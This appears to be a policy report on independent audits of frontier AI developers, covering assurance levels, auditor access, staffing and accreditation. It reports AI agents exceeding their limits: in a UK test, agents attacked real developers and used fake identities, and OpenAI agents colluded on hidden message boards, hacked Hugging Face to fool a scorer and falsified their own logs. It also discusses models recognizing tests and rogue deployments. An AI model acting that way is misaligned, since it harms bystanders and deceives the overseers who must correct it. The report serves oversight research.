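| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through queries, with filters on and off; reasoning traces; some internal documents; key staff | "In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that this model gives material help." | Skilled users could get more out of the model, or the company's statements are false |
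| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff in several departments | "We repeated the company's key tests with the same results, and customers use the model we tested." | The problem is in something the auditor didn't sample, or the company is hiding it |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models, including their weights; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | "None of the company's models gives material help, and we would notice a change that altered this." | The company has tampered with the monitoring itself |
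| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Also computing hardware and tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | "This holds even if the company has tried to deceive us." | The company has used a method of evasion that nobody knows about |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly trusts the company and can report only that a short search found no problems. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, such as publishing only the most favourable test results. An AAL-3 audit should catch most deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

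The higher levels give more assurance about the company's honesty than about the biology. An AAL-4 auditor could be nearly certain which models exist and which tests staff ran. But if those tests measure textbook knowledge instead of practical help, the claim could still be false. An auditor can also defend "did not, in these tests" more easily than "cannot", but even the weaker claim holds only until the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when they no longer hold.

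In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model could afford AAL-2.

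Outsiders got less than AAL-1 access when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A copy of the weights would give a thief the whole model, and a version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator plan an attack. Even an honest evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would be dangerous if they leaked.

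Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage these risks with precautions used in other industries. Evaluators can study a model's internals through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also read sensitive documents on site and use accounts that expire automatically, while the company keeps a record of who opened which file. Recording what evaluators ask the model could reveal secret test questions, so the record should cover only access to documents.

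Secure computing environments could protect both the model and the evaluator's questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried one with the nonprofit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

These precautions make a good case for letting a few vetted evaluators examine a model on the developer's premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They don't justify sending the weights to every auditor who asks, because a developer can't take back stolen weights.

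### The UK test of July 2026

An evaluation can also endanger people who are not involved in it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models on a simulated network. They switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet available to measure what a model could do for a capable attacker.

In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun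 three days earlier.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. Those errors don't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

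The investigation depended on access that most outside evaluators don't get. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that, in one reasoning trace, the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have decided that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. AISI later replayed the scenario and asked the model whether attacking would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model agreed it would be, but attacked anyway when AISI let it continue. An auditor who could only ask the model questions would have been reassured by its answers and would not have seen it attack.

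Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These rates come from one unusual situation and don't show how often the model would attack in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

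Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after this incident and the earlier break-ins, which had happened in another tester's environment. By 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- use a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and verify the seal before each evaluation;
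- check under close supervision whether the model can escape;
- confirm that the task is solvable;
- tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes beyond the agreed limits.

These are sensible precautions, and AISI is adopting several of them. They also leave live monitoring to the evaluator, so Anthropic doesn't need to see the test questions.

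The restriction on internet access may cause evaluators to miss what a model would do with a real connection. A model may also recognize a test more easily on a sealed network. Anthropic allows exceptions, but for unreleased models it first works with the evaluator to establish whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. The company therefore has some influence over how realistic a test of its own model can be.

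Ticong doesn't report why Anthropic later refused to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1, so it isn't clear whether the July incident played a part. Because of the refusal, AISI had no chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

An independent body could write common safety rules for test environments and decide when a test needs internet access. That would protect bystanders without letting developers set the conditions of their own audits. Evaluators would have to accept inspections of their security, which seems fair after July.

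A developer may still refuse access that an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor should count the refusal against the company if it has no good reason. An auditor can also decline to give an opinion. According to miclchen, Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Declining was more useful to the public than a reassuring verdict based on a few days' work would have been.

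## What have outside reviews of frontier developers found?

In 2026, outside reviewers mostly agreed with developers that the risk of catastrophe from current models was low, but they often thought the developers' evidence didn't prove it. METR carried out most of the best-documented reviews, and most of them were about Anthropic.

| Published | Question | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | Is Anthropic right that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage? | About four weeks | Agreed |
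| **May** | Is Anthropic right that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause one by automating research? | Nine weeks | Agreed, for different reasons |
| **May** | Could AI agents inside four developers operate without permission? | One-month assessment window | Plausible on a small scale |
| **August** | Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face? | Six days on site | Mainly to learn how a test was scored |
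| **20 October** | Is Anthropic right that the risk from misaligned models is low? | Nine weeks after Anthropic's report | Agreed, for different reasons |
| **5 November** | Did Anthropic describe the acceleration of its research accurately in August? | Twelve weeks after Anthropic's report | Disagreed |
| **5 November** | How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating? | Eleven weeks | Progress about twice as fast as before |
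| **Not published** | Is Anthropic's August assessment of biological and chemical risk sound? | Under way in October | No public finding |

### Agreement with the developer

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions of its own that substantially help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had called that risk very low but not negligible. METR's reviewers read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and an unredacted copy of the report, which included five passages left out of the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions.

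METR agreed with the conclusion but found several steps in the argument weak. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, because Opus 4.6 may have recognized the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This track record is reasonable evidence, but no reviewer can have it before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful. It also reveals little about how a model behaves inside the company, where the model may have access that no customer gets.

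Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, and METR assessed the new version too. METR still recommends reading its review of the original version.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR next reviewed the risk that the same model might automate research and so bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Anthropic called this risk very low as well. Its autonomy tests had become too easy to rule out much, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the reviewers found the survey unconvincing.

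The crucial question for employees was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model was good enough, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. METR thought the wording might encourage low answers, because the questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

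Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on any of them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Fifteen employees had therefore answered and one had not, which readers could not have worked out from the published report. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

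METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. If AI ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science. Some of the private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported Anthropic's case.

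METR reached a similar verdict on 20 October, in its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

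This time the private evidence made METR more critical. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed a section on the review with the summary that METR questioned the method but affirmed that risk was low. That is accurate, but the reason for the agreement affects how long it will last. A judgement that depends on limited capabilities expires when the models improve, while one that depends on strong safeguards might not.

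Three weeks later, Anthropic promised to log development work, which could help with the monitoring weakness METR described. But the promise was part of the company's policy on accelerated research, so it may not have been a response to the review.

### Disagreement about the pace of research

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR concluded in its review of 5 November that the company had understated the acceleration. The unredacted figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, which is closer to double than most readers would guess from "not yet twice as fast".

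On the same day, METR published a separate assessment based on much more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on how it develops models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

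METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration, but was less sure about this.

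The scores of unreleased models affected the result, and an outsider could see them only with Anthropic's permission. They make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

The interviews and surveys were harder to interpret. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these figures were accurate and nothing else limited research, Anthropic's progress should have accelerated far more than twofold. Researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish, or they may overestimate how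 much AI helps them.

The public can check little of this because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report of about 100 pages. One of METR's most worrying findings is that it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but readers can't examine its reasons because the analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted. METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view.

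METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, but it published a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. Another team might therefore have read the same evidence differently.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Five days later, the company declared that its research threshold had been met, but it based this on forecasts, so METR's measurements may not have been the reason.

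The acceleration also makes METR's October judgement less reassuring. If misalignment risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, and their capabilities are growing twice as fast, that reason will stop applying in about half the time.

### Agents inside four companies

A reviewer who starts from a developer's risk report mostly examines the questions the developer chose to answer. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR instead chose its own question. It asked whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

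Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

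The public report doesn't help much in comparing the four companies, because METR tried not to invite comparisons of their safety. If one company had much weaker monitoring than the others, a reader probably couldn't tell which. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The finding was also soon out of date. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, which the assessment couldn't have caught because it ended in March.

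### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a specified vulnerability and had to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability didn't allow such an attack.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they could produce the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

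The agents therefore looked for information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents attacked the platform and broke into its servers, looking for records of other test runs that might show how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period under investigation, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

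The investigators found from the agents' private reasoning that many already thought their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to fool the scorer. The agents also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined partly to help their "peers". An outsider could easily have taken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers, and a company that knew only that explanation might secure the answers without addressing the agents' wish to fool the scorer.

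The investigators' understanding changed as they received more data. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site in late July, but invited them back twice in August. They first thought a label in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. If they had stopped after the first two days, their report would have included this mistake and left out much else.

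By the end they had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had run in the same ExploitGym experiments.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones it had missed. Future investigators will need a way to verify an agent's log before relying on it.

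Redactions weakened this report less than the acceleration assessment. OpenAI removed some figures and limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what METR noted in the text.

The agreed scope was a bigger limit. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its planned fixes would work, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

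OpenAI then published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. METR didn't see that report in advance or check its claims. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, a safeguard the August investigation had not covered. They found several new vulnerabilities and published the results in October.

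### No public finding on biological weapons

SecureBio's pilot review of the biological and chemical chapter in Anthropic's August report had apparently produced no public findings by early December. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the review is unfinished or Anthropic is withholding an unfavourable result.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors over 11 months ending in April 2026. A reviewer with inside access could check whether any contractor had received dangerous help and why the gap had lasted so long.

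SecureBio also has suitable experience for judging the model tests. In Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026), the group describes building evaluations that test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology.

Another outside group, MCNAIR, has published a review of Anthropic's judgement about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The remaining question was whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

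MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* urged Anthropic to develop new tests for this higher level with outsiders and to expand manual evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for that level in May, at least three months before it released the model. Even if that test was good, a company that relies on old tests may miss what a newer model can do.

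### Few cases, mostly from one reviewer

METR carried out seven of the eight reviews in the table, and six of the eight concern only Anthropic. Anthropic let outsiders look more often, so they found more to criticize, but this doesn't mean its models are the most dangerous. None of the reviews covers xAI or Nvidia, which isn't evidence that either company has fewer problems.

Every developer in METR's reviews took part voluntarily. Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth developer joined and then left. Such reports are probably least likely to include the developers with the most to hide.

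Gaps in a reviewer's knowledge also matter more when there is only one reviewer. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator of how well models could automate other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but didn't investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. No second team appears to have published a judgement on the same unredacted evidence.

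Deception by a developer would be even harder to catch. When METR published its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it acknowledged that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Its access has improved since, but in 2026 it still depended largely on companies to hand over the right files.

It is also hard to tell whether the reviewers were right about the overall level of risk. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20. A year without a catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome on either estimate, so it would be little evidence of which was right. Narrower findings are much easier to check. Anyone with access to Anthropic's files could confirm that one survey respondent never answered the question, and anyone with the ExploitGym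 code could confirm that the agents were wrong about the scorer.

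## Who decides which auditors are qualified, and are there enough of them?

No government yet licenses the people who audit frontier models. Under the EU Code, each developer picks its own outside evaluators, though the AI Office is building a system to score them. California will register auditors, and evaluators have written a standard for themselves. Qualified people are also scarce. By a rough estimate, a year of thorough audits would take about 100 full-time specialists. The teams that METR and Apollo Research have placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI have six people each.

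### What each gatekeeper would find out

Suppose three virologists and two programmers start a firm to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. They know the science, but they have never audited an AI company.

A developer that signed the Code could hire the founders as evaluators if it judged that they met the Code's requirements. Their expertise in the risk can be academic or professional, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), so either a doctorate in virology or years of work in a biosecurity laboratory could count. The Code also requires experience in testing models, where the founders would be weaker. The developer decides how much experience is enough, and it has a reason to accept an evaluator who is unlikely to find problems.

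The AI Office doesn't want to leave decisions about evaluators' qualifications entirely to developers. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator should know the risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts mostly welcomed the proposal but had some concerns, suggested clarifying how the scoring works, and advised on how to score financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October, and says its views may change as the field develops.

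A developer that hired a low-scoring firm would probably find it harder to convince officials that it had followed the Code, even though a score isn't a licence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, who come under separate rules.

The Office hasn't settled how to grade evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, and it will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that event asks whether such evaluators should have public grades, who should award them, and how to give credit for work that a confidentiality agreement keeps secret. The last question matters a lot because some of the best evidence of an evaluator's skill is in reports that nobody outside the developer has read.

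California will mostly check paperwork when it registers auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the five founders would list their certifications, the state laws they audit against, and a written procedure that refers to recognized standards. None of this would show whether they can design a good experiment. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only tests what models can do may not have to register. The state's optional credential for verification organizations should be more demanding, but officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria.

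Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum has twelve member organizations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an individual evaluation but does not certify the firm that carries it out. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

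An AEF-1 checklist helps readers compare the terms of two evaluations, but it has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist covers whether an evaluator's staff work for the developer now, but not whether they did last month. It also requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The virologists could meet all these conditions and still run a bad test.

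International standards offer another way to qualify auditors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for how organizations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Private firms, rather than ISO, audit and certify companies against it, and national accreditation bodies check whether those firms are competent. The audits mainly cover procedures. Under similar guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, auditors check who is responsible for a policy, when the company last reviewed it and whether staff have been trained. A firm could do this work well without employing any biologists, and virologists would probably struggle with it.

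There is no equivalent yet for testing the models. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed an international standard on AI testing, but because testing methods are changing so quickly, it doesn't expect the draft to prescribe any.

### Accountants, lawyers and security testers

Existing professions could do much of the work that Illinois will require from 2028. Accountants know how to sample records, trace an approval back to the person who gave it and notice when a document is missing. A law firm could judge whether a public statement was misleading. Neither an accounting firm nor a law firm would meet the Code's requirements for testing biological risk without hiring specialists.

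Security firms are closer to qualifying. Many already break into clients' systems to test them, so they could test models for cyber offence and would usually have good information security. They would still have to change some habits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that ordinary software auditors expect to inspect the code, and that a model can give different answers to the same question, so one clean result proves little.

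Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier auditing, suggests teams that combine people from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). This seems the quickest way to increase the supply of qualified auditors, because it would let virologists work on biology while accountants checked whether the developer had left out a test.

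Even a mixed team may lack some of the expertise an audit needs. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. The guidelines also call for audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies.

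### How many people would it take?

The following estimate covers one year of outside tests and company audits, and rests on four assumptions:

- Each new model gets outside tests for the Code's four compulsory risks. Three people work on each risk for 20 business days, which comes to 240 staff-days per model.
- Each developer also gets one audit of its conduct. It takes six people about 80 working days, the size and length of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, or 480 staff-days.
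- Between 5 and 15 developers need this work, the range that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had in mind.
- A specialist spends 150 days a year on these jobs, and the rest on building tests, training and leave.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Models per developer that need full tests** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Staff-days for tests** | 2,400 | 9,600 | 21,600 |
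| **Staff-days for company audits** | 2,400 | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| **Total staff-days** | 4,800 | 14,400 | 28,800 |
| **Full-time specialists** | 32 | 96 | 192 |

The total depends most on the number of models. If the Code's exemption for similar models covered half of releases in the middle case, the total would fall to 9,600 staff-days, or 64 people.

METR's six people at Anthropic would supply 900 staff-days if they did nothing else all year. Apollo's assignment adds 480, bringing the total to a little under a tenth of the middle estimate. SecureBio, Transluce, Goodfire and Faculty add more, but some of their assignments are short or narrow.

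Governments have testers too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU (2026). But the EU AI Office's small safety unit can't make up for the shortage of auditors on its own.

About 100 people isn't many for an industry of this size. The AI Office selected 20 organizations for its July workshop, and if all of them could test models, each would need only about five specialists to reach that total. But some were probably selected for their policy work, and programmers can't make up for a shortage of biologists.

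Money should be a smaller problem than recruitment. AVERI doesn't carry out audits, but its budget gives an idea of the cost. Kahn reports that it wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 96 specialists would cost about $45 million. Split among ten developers, that would be $4.5 million each, which is less than 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that Illinois's audit duty covers.

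Much of the money has come from donors instead. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward its $13 million goal.

Qualified people are harder to find. Kahn notes that developers often hire those who understand both the technology and its governance, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) says most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. The commentary supports the FRONTIER Act, arguing that a legal duty to hire verifiers would create a market for them. The think tank interface made a similar case while experts were drafting the Code, arguing that compulsory assessments would give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market. This is plausible, but experts such as virologists take years to train, and Illinois's audits start in 13 months.

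### The September letter and the leaders' statement

Demand may grow faster than these figures assume. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on all frontier companies to take in outside evaluators. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing as individuals. More than 100 people signed at first and more than 200 within weeks. They set five minimum conditions:

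- evaluators are independent and keep editorial control;
- each company takes in several evaluation organizations with different expertise;
- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions;
- companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions;
- evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

If two organizations each did the full set of tests and audits, the middle estimate would double to 192 people. Companies could avoid most of that increase by dividing the risks among evaluators, but then no evaluator would repeat another's work. The signatories ask for "deep relevant technical expertise" without proposing who should judge it. Many of them would benefit from more auditing, though they also want companies to give wider access to researchers outside these arrangements.

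Three days later, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks developers for compulsory tests before release and for independent evaluations with enough access to assess the risks. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported support from nearly 30 countries.

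The leaders also want countries in every region to have trusted evaluators, and they ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such a body could one day accredit auditors across borders, so that a firm wouldn't have to qualify separately in the EU and California. But the statement isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the signatories at the launch. The EU stands out among the supporters because the Commission, whose president signed, can already fine American developers.

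### How strict should accreditation be?

The case for strict accreditation is strongest while developers choose their own evaluators. A company that wants a favorable result can look for a firm that won't find many problems, and the public can't easily tell a lenient audit from a rigorous one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

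But a strict scheme also turns away good evaluators, which can leave some models untested. Suppose ten firms apply, six good and four bad. Each can test six models a year, and developers need tests for 40. If a strict scheme rejects all the bad firms and, by mistake, three good ones, the remaining three can test 18 models. The other 22 get no outside test, and the Code's exemption for failed searches could let developers release them anyway.

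Without accreditation, the ten firms can test all 40 models. Good firms test 24 of them if developers choose firms at random, but 16 if developers go to the bad firms first. The strict scheme produces slightly more good tests than this when developers shop for weak evaluators, and fewer when they choose at random. It also prevents bad tests, which can be worse than no tests if people trust them.

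Accreditors would also have to know what a good evaluation looks like. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI. Methods also go out of date. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot that answers questions, whereas today's models use tools and work through long tasks. Certifying firms to run the older kind of test could keep that test in use for years.

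Any scheme that relies on auditors' track records would favor incumbents. A new firm can't build a track record without access to a developer's models, and developers prefer firms that already have one. METR would score well, and probably deserves to, but the five founders might never get a first assignment.

The AI Office could reduce this problem with a practical exam in which applicants look for a fault planted in a model. For example, the model might be trained to answer questions about pathogens less well than it can. The virologists could then prove their skill without a list of past clients. The Office would need new faults regularly, because applicants would tell others what they had found, and developers might have to supply the models. Firms that passed could work under an experienced evaluator at first, and qualify for one risk at a time.

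Auditors need to meet a stricter standard on information security and conflicts of interest from the start, because officials can check both before the science of evaluation matures.

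## What ties auditors to the companies they examine?

Most auditors of frontier models rely on the companies they examine to grant them access or invite them back, and some rely on them for money. A developer usually chooses its own auditor, supplies the models and documents, and can decline to invite the auditor again. Auditors and developers also hire from the same small pool of people, many of whom worry about the same risks. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it has acknowledged that its need for good relations with them affected what it published.

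### Choosing the auditor

A company can end up with lenient audits without anyone acting dishonestly, by keeping the auditors it likes. Suppose half of all audit firms are strict and report a serious problem in 60% of their audits, while the other half are lenient and do so in 20%. A developer picks a firm at random and, the first time that firm reports a serious problem, replaces it with another random pick. A strict firm lasts 1.7 audits on average and a lenient one lasts five, so in the long run lenient firms carry out three-quarters of the audits.

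Current arrangements mostly let developers pick their own assessors, as the Code, the Illinois law and the Accord all do. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of some assessors' teams, so it could exclude a critic without rejecting the whole organization. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) defends this kind of discretion, arguing that developers can bring in assessors when a test is most likely to be informative. Developers could also use that discretion to avoid tests they expect to be embarrassing.

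Companies sometimes keep working with auditors who criticize them. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, five months after METR criticized the staff survey behind one of the company's risk reports. A company that wants a credible audit has a reason to keep a reviewer known for criticism.

A developer might also try to buy its assessor. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but another assessor's owners might hope for a similar offer and avoid offending the likely buyer.

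### Money and free use of models

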